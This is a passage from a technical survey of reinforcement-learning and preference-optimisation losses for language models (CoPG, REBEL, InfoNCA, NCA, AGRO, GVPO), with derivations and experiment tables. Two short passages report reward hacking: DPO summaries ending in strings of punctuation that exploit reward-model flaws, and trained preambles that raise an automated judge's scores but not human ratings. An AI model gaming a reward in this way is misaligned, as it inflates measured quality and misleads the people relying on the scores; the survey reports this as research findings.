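The larger experiments used Llama 2 7B, first on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries and trained a reward model on human comparisons. The reward model matched 72.8% of human choices in the validation data, and they then treated its scores as the true reward. They re-ranked the training pairs by these scores so that DPO and IPO would be trained towards the same goal as CoPG. Each method was trained offline for two passes, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 128 pairs per batch.

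They tried six values of $\beta$ for each method, from 0.01 to 1 for CoPG and DPO and from 0.003 to 0.3 for IPO. CoPG reliably raised the reward when $\beta$ was between 0.03 and 0.1. Above that range, the policy stayed closer to the reference and gained less reward. Below it, training became unstable and the reward fell. This was not visible in the validation loss, and they could detect it only by generating new summaries and scoring them. DPO behaved similarly over about the same range. IPO worked at lower values and showed no large drop in reward within the range tested.

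| Method | Best β on TL;DR | Information used from each pair | Order by final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPG | 0.06 | Difference between scores | Highest |
| IPO | 0.01 | Which score is higher | Second |
| DPO | 0.1 | Which score is higher | Lowest |

The ranking comes from a second set of runs at the best $\beta$ for each method, scored on 1,024 validation prompts. CoPG reached a higher reward than the other two methods, and did so sooner.

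DPO came last, although in theory it has the same optimum as CoPG when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Flet-Berliac and colleagues suggest that DPO would have to see several rankings of the same pair to converge. But if the reward model always ranks the higher-scoring summary first, repeated rankings would all agree, and the DPO loss would have no finite minimum. A fairer comparison would give DPO the probability $\sigma(r-r')$ as a soft label, as the developers of Ministral 3 did. The minimum for each pair would then be at $\Delta=(r-r')/\beta$, which is CoPG's target. The experiment therefore shows that discarding the scores hurts performance, but not that the squared loss is the best way to use them.

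Flet-Berliac and colleagues ran the same procedure on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH) to see how much divergence each method needed to gain reward. CoPG obtained higher rewards at lower KL divergence than DPO and IPO, and DPO tended to drift furthest from the reference. For each method, they plotted responses from different stages of training at the $\beta$ that gave the highest final reward. Each curve therefore shows a single run, and another $\beta$ could give a method a different trade-off.

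Contrastive Policy Gradient reports that reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model, became noticeable after two passes over the TL;DR data. In one of the paper's two printed examples, DPO's summary ends in several lines of alternating question marks and exclamation marks. CoPG's summaries of the same posts remain readable, but two posts are too few to show that it is more resistant to reward hacking. The paper acknowledges that CoPG assumes a reliable reward and that only the KL penalty protects it from a bad one.

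The same reward model supplied the training signal and the final scores, so these tests show that CoPG can optimise a given score offline, but not that people would prefer the resulting summaries. The paper also includes no experiments with unit tests or textual entailment, the rewards that motivated the method, although the authors expect CoPG to have a larger advantage when the reward does not come from preference data.

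### Later uses

*Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere, where Flet-Berliac and colleagues developed CoPG, later used it to train a commercial model with both learned and verifiable rewards. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted the loss to train a model that writes preambles (instructions placed before a question) to raise the scores an automated judge gives another model's answers. For the smallest model they tested, the judge's average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. Human raters gave the answers 6.22 without the preambles and 6.24 with them, which illustrates how heavily a method that can optimise any score depends on the choice of score.

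### REBEL

Other researchers arrived at nearly the same squared loss in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), which presents it as distillation. The policy's implicit reward is trained to match the reward differences of a separate model. This model can be much larger than the policy because it is not needed after training, and it can score any number of unlabelled pairs.

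Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, began with reinforcement learning and looked for a simpler replacement for PPO. Their algorithm repeats two steps. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates a response $y$ to each prompt, and a second response $y'$ comes either from $\pi_t$ or from another source, such as a fixed dataset. The algorithm then finds the next policy by minimising

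$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r-r'-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

This is CoPG's loss with the previous policy $\pi_t$ in place of the fixed reference. The two losses are the same in the first round and differ after that. If each round reaches its exact minimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(t\,r/\beta)$. In the three-response example, the best response has a probability of 0.705 after one round, 0.879 after two and 0.952 after three, whereas CoPG stops at 0.705. Unless the reward includes a penalty for leaving the reference, REBEL therefore moves towards putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response, and $\beta$ controls only how fast.

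Gao and colleagues prefer the moving reference because it allows stronger guarantees. They argue that with a fixed reference, successive policies can move around the starting point without steadily improving. They also connect REBEL to the natural policy gradient, an older algorithm that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. Solving REBEL's regression approximately, with one step of the Gauss–Newton method, gives exactly that algorithm. The natural policy gradient needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a language model. REBEL avoids this by minimising the squared loss with an ordinary optimiser.

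Their main theorem compares REBEL with any other policy. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the learned policies has an expected reward that falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error on the kind of pairs used in training, and $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the other policy and its probability under the source of $y'$. The theorem does not require the regression to be accurate for every response, which no finite dataset could ensure. But if the source of $y'$ is a million times less likely than the other policy to produce some response, $C$ is at least a million, and the guarantee is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

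Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR with Pythia models, generating both responses from the current policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one.

| Parameters | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.4 | not tested | 77.6 | 78.1 |

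The comparison with iterative DPO best shows the value of scores. Both methods generated new responses and used the same reward model, but iterative DPO converted each pair of scores into a win and a loss. Keeping the difference between the scores added 7.9 points for the smallest model and 7.1 for the middle one, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points between runs. Ordinary DPO trailed by more, but it trained only on the fixed preference dataset, so its gap also reflects the lack of new responses. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's lead over PPO is too small to matter, and the PPO figure comes from a different paper.

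A test with Llama 3 8B Instruct comes closer to offline CoPG. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues generated five responses, scored them with a reward model and kept the best and the worst. They trained DPO and the first round of REBEL on these pairs. In that round the previous policy was the reference policy, so REBEL's loss was identical to CoPG's. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL scored 48.3% and DPO 44.9% after correction for length, but the uncorrected scores were almost equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%. The two methods were also within half a point of each other on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. A second round of REBEL raised its corrected AlpacaEval score to 50.0% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.4, possibly because of overfitting. The advantage may have been smaller here because every pair consisted of the best and the worst of five responses, so the order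 already gave much of the information in the scores.

### InfoNCA and NCA

Many datasets contain more than two scored responses to each prompt. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, compare all of them at once. Their method InfoNCA converts the rewards of $K$ responses into one set of weights and the implicit rewards into another, and minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

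$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\beta\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\ell_j}}.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ determines how strongly the target weights favour the best response. Adding the same number to every implicit reward leaves the weights $q_i$ unchanged, so the soft value cancels as it does in a pair. The loss is lowest when the $q_i$ match the target weights. At $\alpha=1$ this means $\beta(\ell_i-\ell_j)=r_i-r_j$ for any two responses in the group, which is CoPG's condition. At other temperatures, minimising the loss gives the exact solution for a regularisation strength of $\alpha\beta$ instead of $\beta$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all the target weight moves to the best response, and with $K=2$ the loss becomes DPO's.

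The methods differ in the size of their updates before they reach the optimum. InfoNCA weights the gradient of each implicit reward by $p_i-q_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. With the three responses of the example as one group at $\alpha=1$, the first update raises the best response with a weight of 0.21, lowers the worst with the same weight and barely changes the middle one. In CoPG, the weight is proportional to the remaining gap, so one mistakenly extreme score can dominate a batch. InfoNCA limits the effect of such a score, but is slower to separate responses whose rewards really do differ greatly.

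Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. DPO on these data usually pairs the best response with a random one of the other three, discarding two responses and all the ratings. The table compares this standard setup with DPO on more pairs and with the two new methods. GPT-4 judges MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and the last column comes from human comparisons.

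| Method | Data per prompt | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) | Wins against standard DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and one other | 7.34 | 90.6 | – |
| DPO | Best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO | All six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | Four scored responses | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | Four scored responses | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the best automatic scores. In the human comparisons, however, DPO did about as well as InfoNCA and NCA when it paired the best response with each of the others, so these comparisons are weaker evidence for using ratings. Part of the benefit seems to come from using more responses. In a separate test, increasing the number of responses from two to four while keeping the best one raised InfoNCA's MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52.

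The second method, NCA, addresses a side effect of comparing responses only with each other. Under DPO and InfoNCA, the probability of even the best response can fall during training, as long as the others fall faster. NCA therefore gives each response a target of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[p_i\log\sigma(\beta\ell_i)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-\beta\ell_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises a response's log-ratio and the second lowers it. At the start of training, a response becomes more likely if its weight $p_i$ is above the average of $1/K$. With $\beta=1$, the terms balance when

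$$\ell_i=\frac{r_i}{\alpha}-\log\left(\frac1K\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}\right).$$

This is the exact solution for a regularisation strength of $\alpha$, except that an average over $K$ responses replaces the partition function. The solution again depends on the soft value, which NCA estimates from a few samples. The same response can therefore have different targets in different groups, and the estimate is biased if the responses do not come from the reference policy.

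Stopping the decline can be worth this loss of exactness. Chen, He and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a dataset of ranked pairs for reasoning tasks. Across eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5% before this training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. Two sets of simple arithmetic problems account for most of NCA's gain. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8×7B, DPO lowered the average from 56.3% to 50.1%, while NCA raised it to 57.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to NCA keeping the preferred responses from becoming less likely, since in reasoning data these are often the correct answers. They recommend NCA for such tasks and consider DPO better suited to general instruction-following, where the preferred response is only the better of two.

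## How the objectives reduce to one another

DRO and CoPG both minimise the variance of the regularised reward among responses to the same prompt. DRO trains a second network to predict the soft value $V(x)$, while CoPG compares two responses so that $V(x)$ cancels. Under the optimal policy, all responses to a prompt have the same regularised reward, so the variance is zero. IPO, DPO and the ordinary policy gradient follow from the same expression after a change in the feedback, the loss function or the source of the responses.

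### From DRO to CoPG

Fix a prompt and a policy. Write $R=r-\beta\ell$ for the regularised reward of a response, where $\ell$ is its log-ratio, and $\bar R_\mu$ for the average of $R$ over the sampling distribution $\mu$. The DRO loss then splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R-V)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(R)+\tfrac12\,(V-\bar R_\mu)^2.$$

The value network affects only the second part, which is zero when $V=\bar R_\mu$. Minimising over $V$ therefore leaves half the variance of the regularised reward, as Richemond and colleagues show in an appendix.

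Estimating a variance takes at least two responses to the same prompt. Let $R$ and $R'$ be the regularised rewards of two independent draws from $\mu$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-R')^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[R^2]-2\,\bar R_\mu^2=2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(R).$$

The left side is the CoPG loss, so

$$\min_V\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(R)=\tfrac14\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPG}}(\pi).$$

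Richemond and colleagues write ½ instead of ¼, which does not change where the minimum is. In the problem with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1 and $\mu=(0.1,0.2,0.7)$, the variance at the start of training is 0.3025. The DRO loss with the best $V$ is 0.151, and the CoPG loss is 0.605, four times as large.

These figures use the best $V$ for the starting policy. With the soft value, which is the best $V$ only at the optimum, the initial DRO loss would be 0.452. Training would still lead to the same policy, but through different updates.

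CoPG also allows the two responses to come from different distributions, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The loss then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-R')^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_{\mu_1}(R)+\mathrm{Var}_{\mu_2}(R)+\big(\bar R_{\mu_1}-\bar R_{\mu_2}\big)^2.$$

For example, if one source is human writers and the other is an older model, the last term makes the two sources' average regularised rewards equal.

The variance must be taken separately for each prompt, but DRO-P, the version of DRO without a value network, takes it across a batch in which every response answers a different prompt. The batch variance is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' averages. At the optimal policy, the first part is zero, but the second is the variance of the soft value, which is positive whenever some prompts are harder than others. Minimising the batch variance can therefore move the policy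 away from the optimum, which may explain why DRO-P did worse than DRO-V.

### From CoPG to the policy gradient and RLOO

Differentiating half the variance, with $\mu$ held fixed, gives

$$\nabla\,\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_\mu(R)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R-\bar R_\mu)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

If $\mu$ is the current policy, the term with $\bar R_\mu$ averages to zero and the rest is $-\beta\nabla J$. A step that reduces the variance is then a step along the ordinary policy gradient.

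This also holds for the finite samples that training uses. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a policy-gradient method that generates $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the average regularised reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each one. With $k=2$, the baseline for each response is the regularised reward of the other, and Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that the update is exactly CoPG's. For larger groups, rearranging the sum gives

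$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_i)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big).$$

RLOO therefore adds up the CoPG updates for every pair in the group and divides by $k-1$. If the group contains each of the three example responses once, RLOO gives them weights of 1, 0.25 and −1.25 at the start of training. The best response gets a weight of 1 because its leads over the other two, 0.5 and 1.5, average 1.

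The usual derivation of RLOO needs responses from the current policy, but CoPG's does not. Flet-Berliac and colleagues conclude that the RLOO update is valid for responses from any source. This holds only if the log-ratio is part of the reward and is recomputed as the policy changes, so it does not hold for an implementation that adds a separate KL penalty to the loss.

### From scores to rankings

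To turn CoPG into IPO, give the winner of each pair a reward of ¼ and the loser −¼. The difference is ½, so the CoPG loss becomes

$$\big(\tfrac12-\beta\Delta\big)^2=\beta^2\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

which is IPO's loss times a constant. Any two rewards that differ by ½ would do.

The two methods still have different optimal policies, because these rewards belong to a comparison and not to a response. A response can receive ¼ in one pair and −¼ in the next, so no policy can bring the loss to zero. What the squared loss does instead is fit averages. For responses drawn independently from $\mu$, setting its derivative to zero gives

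$$\beta\,\ell(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\text{target difference between } y \text{ and } y'\big]+\text{constant}.$$

With real scores, the average score difference is the response's own reward minus a constant, which gives the exact solution $\pi^*$. With scores of ±¼, the average difference is the response's win rate against $\mu$ minus ½, which gives IPO's optimum.

DPO uses the same difference in log-ratios but applies a logistic loss. For a given pair, each of these methods makes an update equal to a weight times $\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$, the direction that raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The table gives the weights, up to a constant factor, for the best and worst of the three responses, whose rewards differ by 1.5.

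| Method | Weight | At βΔ = 0 | At βΔ = 1.5 | At βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPG | r_w − r_l − βΔ | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| IPO | ½ − βΔ | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| DPO, best response always wins | σ(−βΔ) | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.047 |
| DPO, soft labels | σ(r_w − r_l) − σ(βΔ) | 0.318 | 0 | −0.135 |

IPO and DPO start with identical updates, but as the margin grows, IPO's weight at first falls four times as fast. With soft labels, DPO's weight is at most 1 in absolute value, so a few extreme scores have less influence than they do in CoPG.

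### AGRO and groups of any size

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, begin with the variance itself. They call the property that all responses have equal regularised rewards at the optimum "generation consistency" (the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2026 has "response consistency"). Their algorithm, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), minimises

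$$\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}(R)\big].$$

They prove that $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser, under the same condition on $\mu$ as for DRO and CoPG.

The number of responses per prompt, $n$, determines how to estimate this loss. A single response has no variance, so the method must learn $V$, and the result is DRO. Two responses give CoPG. For any larger group, AGRO follows the gradient estimate

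$$-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),$$

which is RLOO's update on responses from any source.

The first version of the AGRO paper called the baseline in this formula optional, saying that it reduced noise and averaged to zero. It averages to zero only for responses from the current policy, and the second version corrected the statement. The algorithm had included the baseline from the start, so the mistake affected the explanation more than the method.

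The table puts all the objectives side by side, with $R$ and $R'$ for the regularised rewards of two responses.

| Method | Feedback | Treatment of V | Loss | Optimum | Responses needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Scores | A second network learns it | ½(R − V)² | π* | One, from any source |
| CoPG | Scores | Cancels within a pair | (R − R′)² | π* | Two, from any source |
| AGRO, off-policy form | Scores | The other responses' average R replaces it | ½ variance of R under μ | π* | Two or more, from any source |
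| AGRO, on-policy form | Scores | The same | ½ variance of R under π | π* | Two or more, from the current policy |
| Policy gradient | Scores | Not needed, since any baseline averages out | −J | π* | One, from the current policy |
| RLOO | Scores | The other responses' average R serves as baseline | −J | π* | Two or more, from the current policy |
| IPO | Rankings | Cancels within a pair | (½ − βΔ)² | Proportional to π_ref × exp(win rate/β) | One ranked pair, from any source |
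| DPO | Rankings | Cancels within a pair | −log σ(βΔ) | π* if preferences follow Bradley–Terry | One ranked pair, from any source |

The last column gives the number of responses needed to compute the loss, not to find the optimum.

### The extra term in on-policy AGRO

AGRO has a second form for responses from the current policy. The variance is then an average over a distribution that itself changes with the policy, and its full gradient has two terms:

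$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R-\bar R_\pi)\nabla\log\pi\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R-\bar R_\pi)^2\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

The first term is the policy gradient multiplied by $-\beta$. Since training moves against the gradient, the second term makes a response less likely if its regularised reward is unusually far from the average in either direction. For the three responses at the start of training, the first term changes the logits by 0.111, 0.028 and −0.139, and the second by −0.009, 0.060 and −0.051. The second term slightly lowers the logit of the best response and raises that of the middle one.

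Tang, Cohen and colleagues argue that neither term dominates the other, because the deviations $R-\bar R_\pi$ are proportional to $\beta$. This holds near the optimum, but at the start of training the log-ratios are zero, so the deviations equal those of the reward, no matter how small $\beta$ is.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the policy is right with probability $p$. The variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as the policy approaches being always right or always wrong. Evaluating both terms at the starting policy shows that an update raises $p$ only if $p>\tfrac12-\beta$. The uniqueness theorem does not rule out movement towards wrong answers, because a policy that gives them nearly all its probability can have a variance arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

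### AGRO's experiments

Tang, Cohen and colleagues tested AGRO on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They fine-tuned the model on the 7,500 training problems, then trained it with 64 prompts per update and four responses to each prompt. A response earned 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. They compared three methods that generated new responses throughout training, all at $\beta=0.001$.

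| Method | Gain in test accuracy over the reference |
|---|---|
| Regularised policy gradient (RLOO) | About 4 points |
| AGRO, off-policy form | About 4 points |
| AGRO, on-policy form | About 7 points |

The first two methods performed alike, as expected, because their expected updates are the same when all responses are new. The advantage of the on-policy form is harder to interpret because it comes from only two runs per method, and because at such a small $\beta$ the extra term should initially work against correct answers on any problem the model solves less than half the time. Gains on easier problems may have outweighed losses on harder ones, but the paper reports no results by difficulty that could confirm this.

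The offline test used a fixed set of responses generated by the reference policy. Policy-gradient training without regularisation collapsed after repeated passes over the data. With $\beta=0.01$ for both methods, AGRO reached a higher peak than a policy gradient with a KL penalty and was also ahead after the same number of passes.

In a third test, stored responses from earlier in training replaced new ones half the time. Learning was slower per update, but the policy gained as much reward for a given divergence from the reference as with new responses alone. AGRO and the KL-penalised policy gradient did not differ significantly in this test, so the benefit of the off-policy correction appeared only when the data were far from the current policy. The researchers report that AGRO can still become unstable on extremely off-policy data and suggest combining it with importance sampling.

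### Why the penalty is squared

The original training problem penalises the KL divergence, but off-policy AGRO penalises a squared quantity. Expanding the variance shows where it comes from:

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r-\beta\ell)=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r)-\beta\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(r,\ell)-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\ell)\Big].$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so training raises the covariance between rewards and log-ratios while penalising the variance of the log-ratios. For a given $V$, DRO penalises the average of $\ell^2$ instead of the variance.

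When responses are sampled from the current policy, both penalties have the same expected gradient as the KL divergence. The gradient of $\tfrac12\ell^2$ is $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, and its average over these responses is the KL gradient. The values can still differ. At the optimum of the three-response problem, the average of $\tfrac12\ell^2$ is 0.295 and the KL divergence is 0.385.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that more accurate estimates of the KL divergence can give worse gradients. The plain log-ratio is an unbiased estimate, but its derivative averages to zero, so adding it to the loss adds only noise to the gradient. Shah and colleagues found that this noise could destabilise training, as it did with a Llama model at three of the four values of $\beta$ they tried.

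A popular lower-noise estimate, $\ell+\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$, is also unbiased, but differentiating it gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Tang and Munos show that training then converges to another policy,

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response problem, this policy gives the worst response a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.035.

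Off-policy, the squared penalty and the KL penalty have different gradients, and only the squared one leads to $\pi^*$. Suppose the data distribution is $\mu=(0.1,0.2,0.7)$ and we combine the reward term from these data with an exact KL penalty. The worst response makes up 70% of the data, so the reward term lowers its logit by 0.245 times the learning rate at every step. The KL penalty weights each response by its probability under the policy, so it has less effect on the worst response as that response becomes less likely. At $\beta=0.5$, the penalty can raise this logit by at most 0.112 times the learning rate per step. The probability of the worst response therefore falls towards zero, and the policy settles at about 0.485 for the best response and 0.515 for the middle one.

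The squared penalty and the reward term both weight each response by its frequency in the data, so they can balance for every response, however common or rare. Tang, Cohen and colleagues confirmed the difference in a small simulation with data from the reference policy, in which AGRO converged to $\pi^*$ and the KL-penalised policy gradient did not. The squared penalty is also practical offline because it needs only stored responses, whereas estimating the KL gradient requires new responses from the current policy.

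### Path consistency and trajectory balance

Nachum and colleagues, who proved the consistency property for tasks with many steps, also trained on squared violations of it, in a method called path consistency learning. For any sequence of actions from state $s_1$ to state $s_t$, the optimal policy of their entropy-regularised problem satisfies, without discounting,

$$V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big[r_i-\beta\log\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)\big].$$

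The algorithm trains a policy network and a value network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. It uses new sequences and stored old ones, picking mostly high-reward sequences from the store.

In a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The value is zero at the end of the response because no further reward is possible. If the only reward $r(x,y)$ comes at the end, the equation for the full path from prompt to end of response becomes $V^*(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$. This is DRO's condition without the reference policy. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up method, Trust-PCL, replaced entropy with relative entropy, another name for KL divergence.

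Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that their squared error is biased when actions have random consequences, because the average over next states should be taken before squaring. Text generation does not have this problem, since adding a particular token to a text always produces the same new text. Nachum and colleagues also found that a single network could supply both the policy and the value if its outputs estimate the value of each action, because the soft value can be computed directly from those outputs.

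Tang, Cohen and colleagues also relate their condition to generative flow networks. These networks build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a positive score. One way to train them is trajectory balance, which compares the probability of a complete construction path with the score of the finished object and learns the normalising constant $Z$ at the same time. In general, different paths can lead to the same object, and the loss has to account for this, but a sequence of tokens has only one left-to-right path. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ as the score, the loss is

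$$\Big(\log Z+\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\big(r-V-\beta\ell\big)^2.$$

This is DRO's loss multiplied by a constant. Estimating $\log Z$ from the average of several responses, instead of learning it, gives AGRO's variance.

The same loss also works for image generators. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) derives it from importance sampling. When samples from a model $\pi$ stand in for samples from the target distribution $\pi^*$, each needs a weight proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/\pi$. The logarithm of this weight is $R/\beta$, up to a constant. Minimising its variance makes the weights equal, and the model's samples then follow the target.

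### Same optimum, different training

Methods with the same optimum can reach it at different speeds, and with a finite dataset they may not reach it at all. One reason is that some estimate the loss with more noise than others. Given four responses to a prompt, AGRO compares all six possible pairs, while CoPG makes only two comparisons if the responses are split into two separate pairs. If regularised rewards are normally distributed, AGRO's loss estimate then has a third less variance than CoPG's.

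The variance identity assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, but many datasets pair the best of several responses with the worst. On such data, CoPG's loss is still zero at $\pi^*$, but it no longer equals twice the variance under the distribution that generated the responses, and it puts more weight on the best and worst responses.

These weights affect the final policy if the network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly. The policy gradient maximises $J$, which is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so it finds the best approximation to $\pi^*$ on the responses that the policy itself produces. Offline CoPG and DRO find the best approximation on the responses in the dataset. If the dataset consists mostly of poor answers, they can fit those closely and still have large errors on the good answers that users would see.

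Ou and colleagues' experiments show that results can depend heavily on details outside the main loss. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two versions of their method that differed only in how they assigned rewards to the intermediate steps of image generation. One version raised the score used for training from 0.237 to 0.272 and reduced a measure of image diversity from 0.439 to 0.367. The other raised the score further, to 0.282, but reduced diversity much more, to 0.292.

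A shared derivation does not guarantee a shared optimum either. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) treat both preference-based and reward-based training as ways to estimate a statistical divergence between good and bad responses. In reward-based training, good responses are those that score above the policy's current average. With the loss functions they recommend, repeated training concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses, even though the loss contains the same log-ratios and $\beta$ as DPO. In the three-response problem, the best response's probability would approach 1, compared with 0.705 under $\pi^*$.

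## Training on fresh and on outdated samples

Developers who train a model to reason usually intend to train on-policy, on responses from the current model, but in large systems they rarely manage it. One reason is the mismatch that Han and Hu describe: the software that generates responses (the inference engine) and the software that computes gradients (the trainer) implement the arithmetic differently. Another is that developers run both programs at once to avoid idle hardware, so the inference engine often holds an older copy of the parameters (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*).

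These gaps can ruin a training run. Ritter and colleagues cite measurements in which sudden increases in the KL divergence between the engine and the trainer contributed to collapse under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and limits updates with PPO's clipping.

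Some developers try to correct for off-policy data by adding importance ratios between the trainer and the generation engine, which increases the variance. Others modify the engine to match the trainer, which slows generation and does not correct for samples generated with old parameters. Clipping also gives limited protection. The two policies are the same at the first step of an update, so nothing is clipped, and if that step is too large, clipping cannot move the policy back.

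Losses built on the consistency equation avoid the problem, since their optimum does not depend on which policy produced the responses. They require the soft value $V(x)$. Reasoning data usually contain several responses to each prompt, so a developer can estimate $V(x)$ from those responses instead of training a value network as DRO does.

### Three substitutes for the soft value

Take a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_i$ and log-ratios $\ell_i$. The methods in this family minimise

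$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(r_i-\hat V-\beta\ell_i\big)^2$$

with different choices of $\hat V$.

| Substitute for V | Formula | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | $\bar r$ | Squared losses with a plain group baseline |
| Log-sum-exp | $\beta\log\big(\tfrac1G\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}\big)$ | A*-PO, OAPL |
| Mean regularised reward | $\bar r-\beta\bar\ell$ | GVPO |

Ritter and colleagues classify the training of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as a squared-loss method that uses a group baseline instead of estimating $V$. Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony applies the trajectory balance loss, which equals DRO's loss up to a constant factor, in the same asynchronous setting.

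Group variance policy optimisation (GVPO) comes from Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*. Its loss compares how far each reward lies from the group average with how far each implicit reward does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GVPO}}=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[(r_i-\bar r)-\beta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\Big]^2.$$

This is the within-group variance of the regularised reward, the quantity that CoPG and AGRO also minimise. Zhang and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ is again its only minimiser, under a similar condition on the source of the responses.

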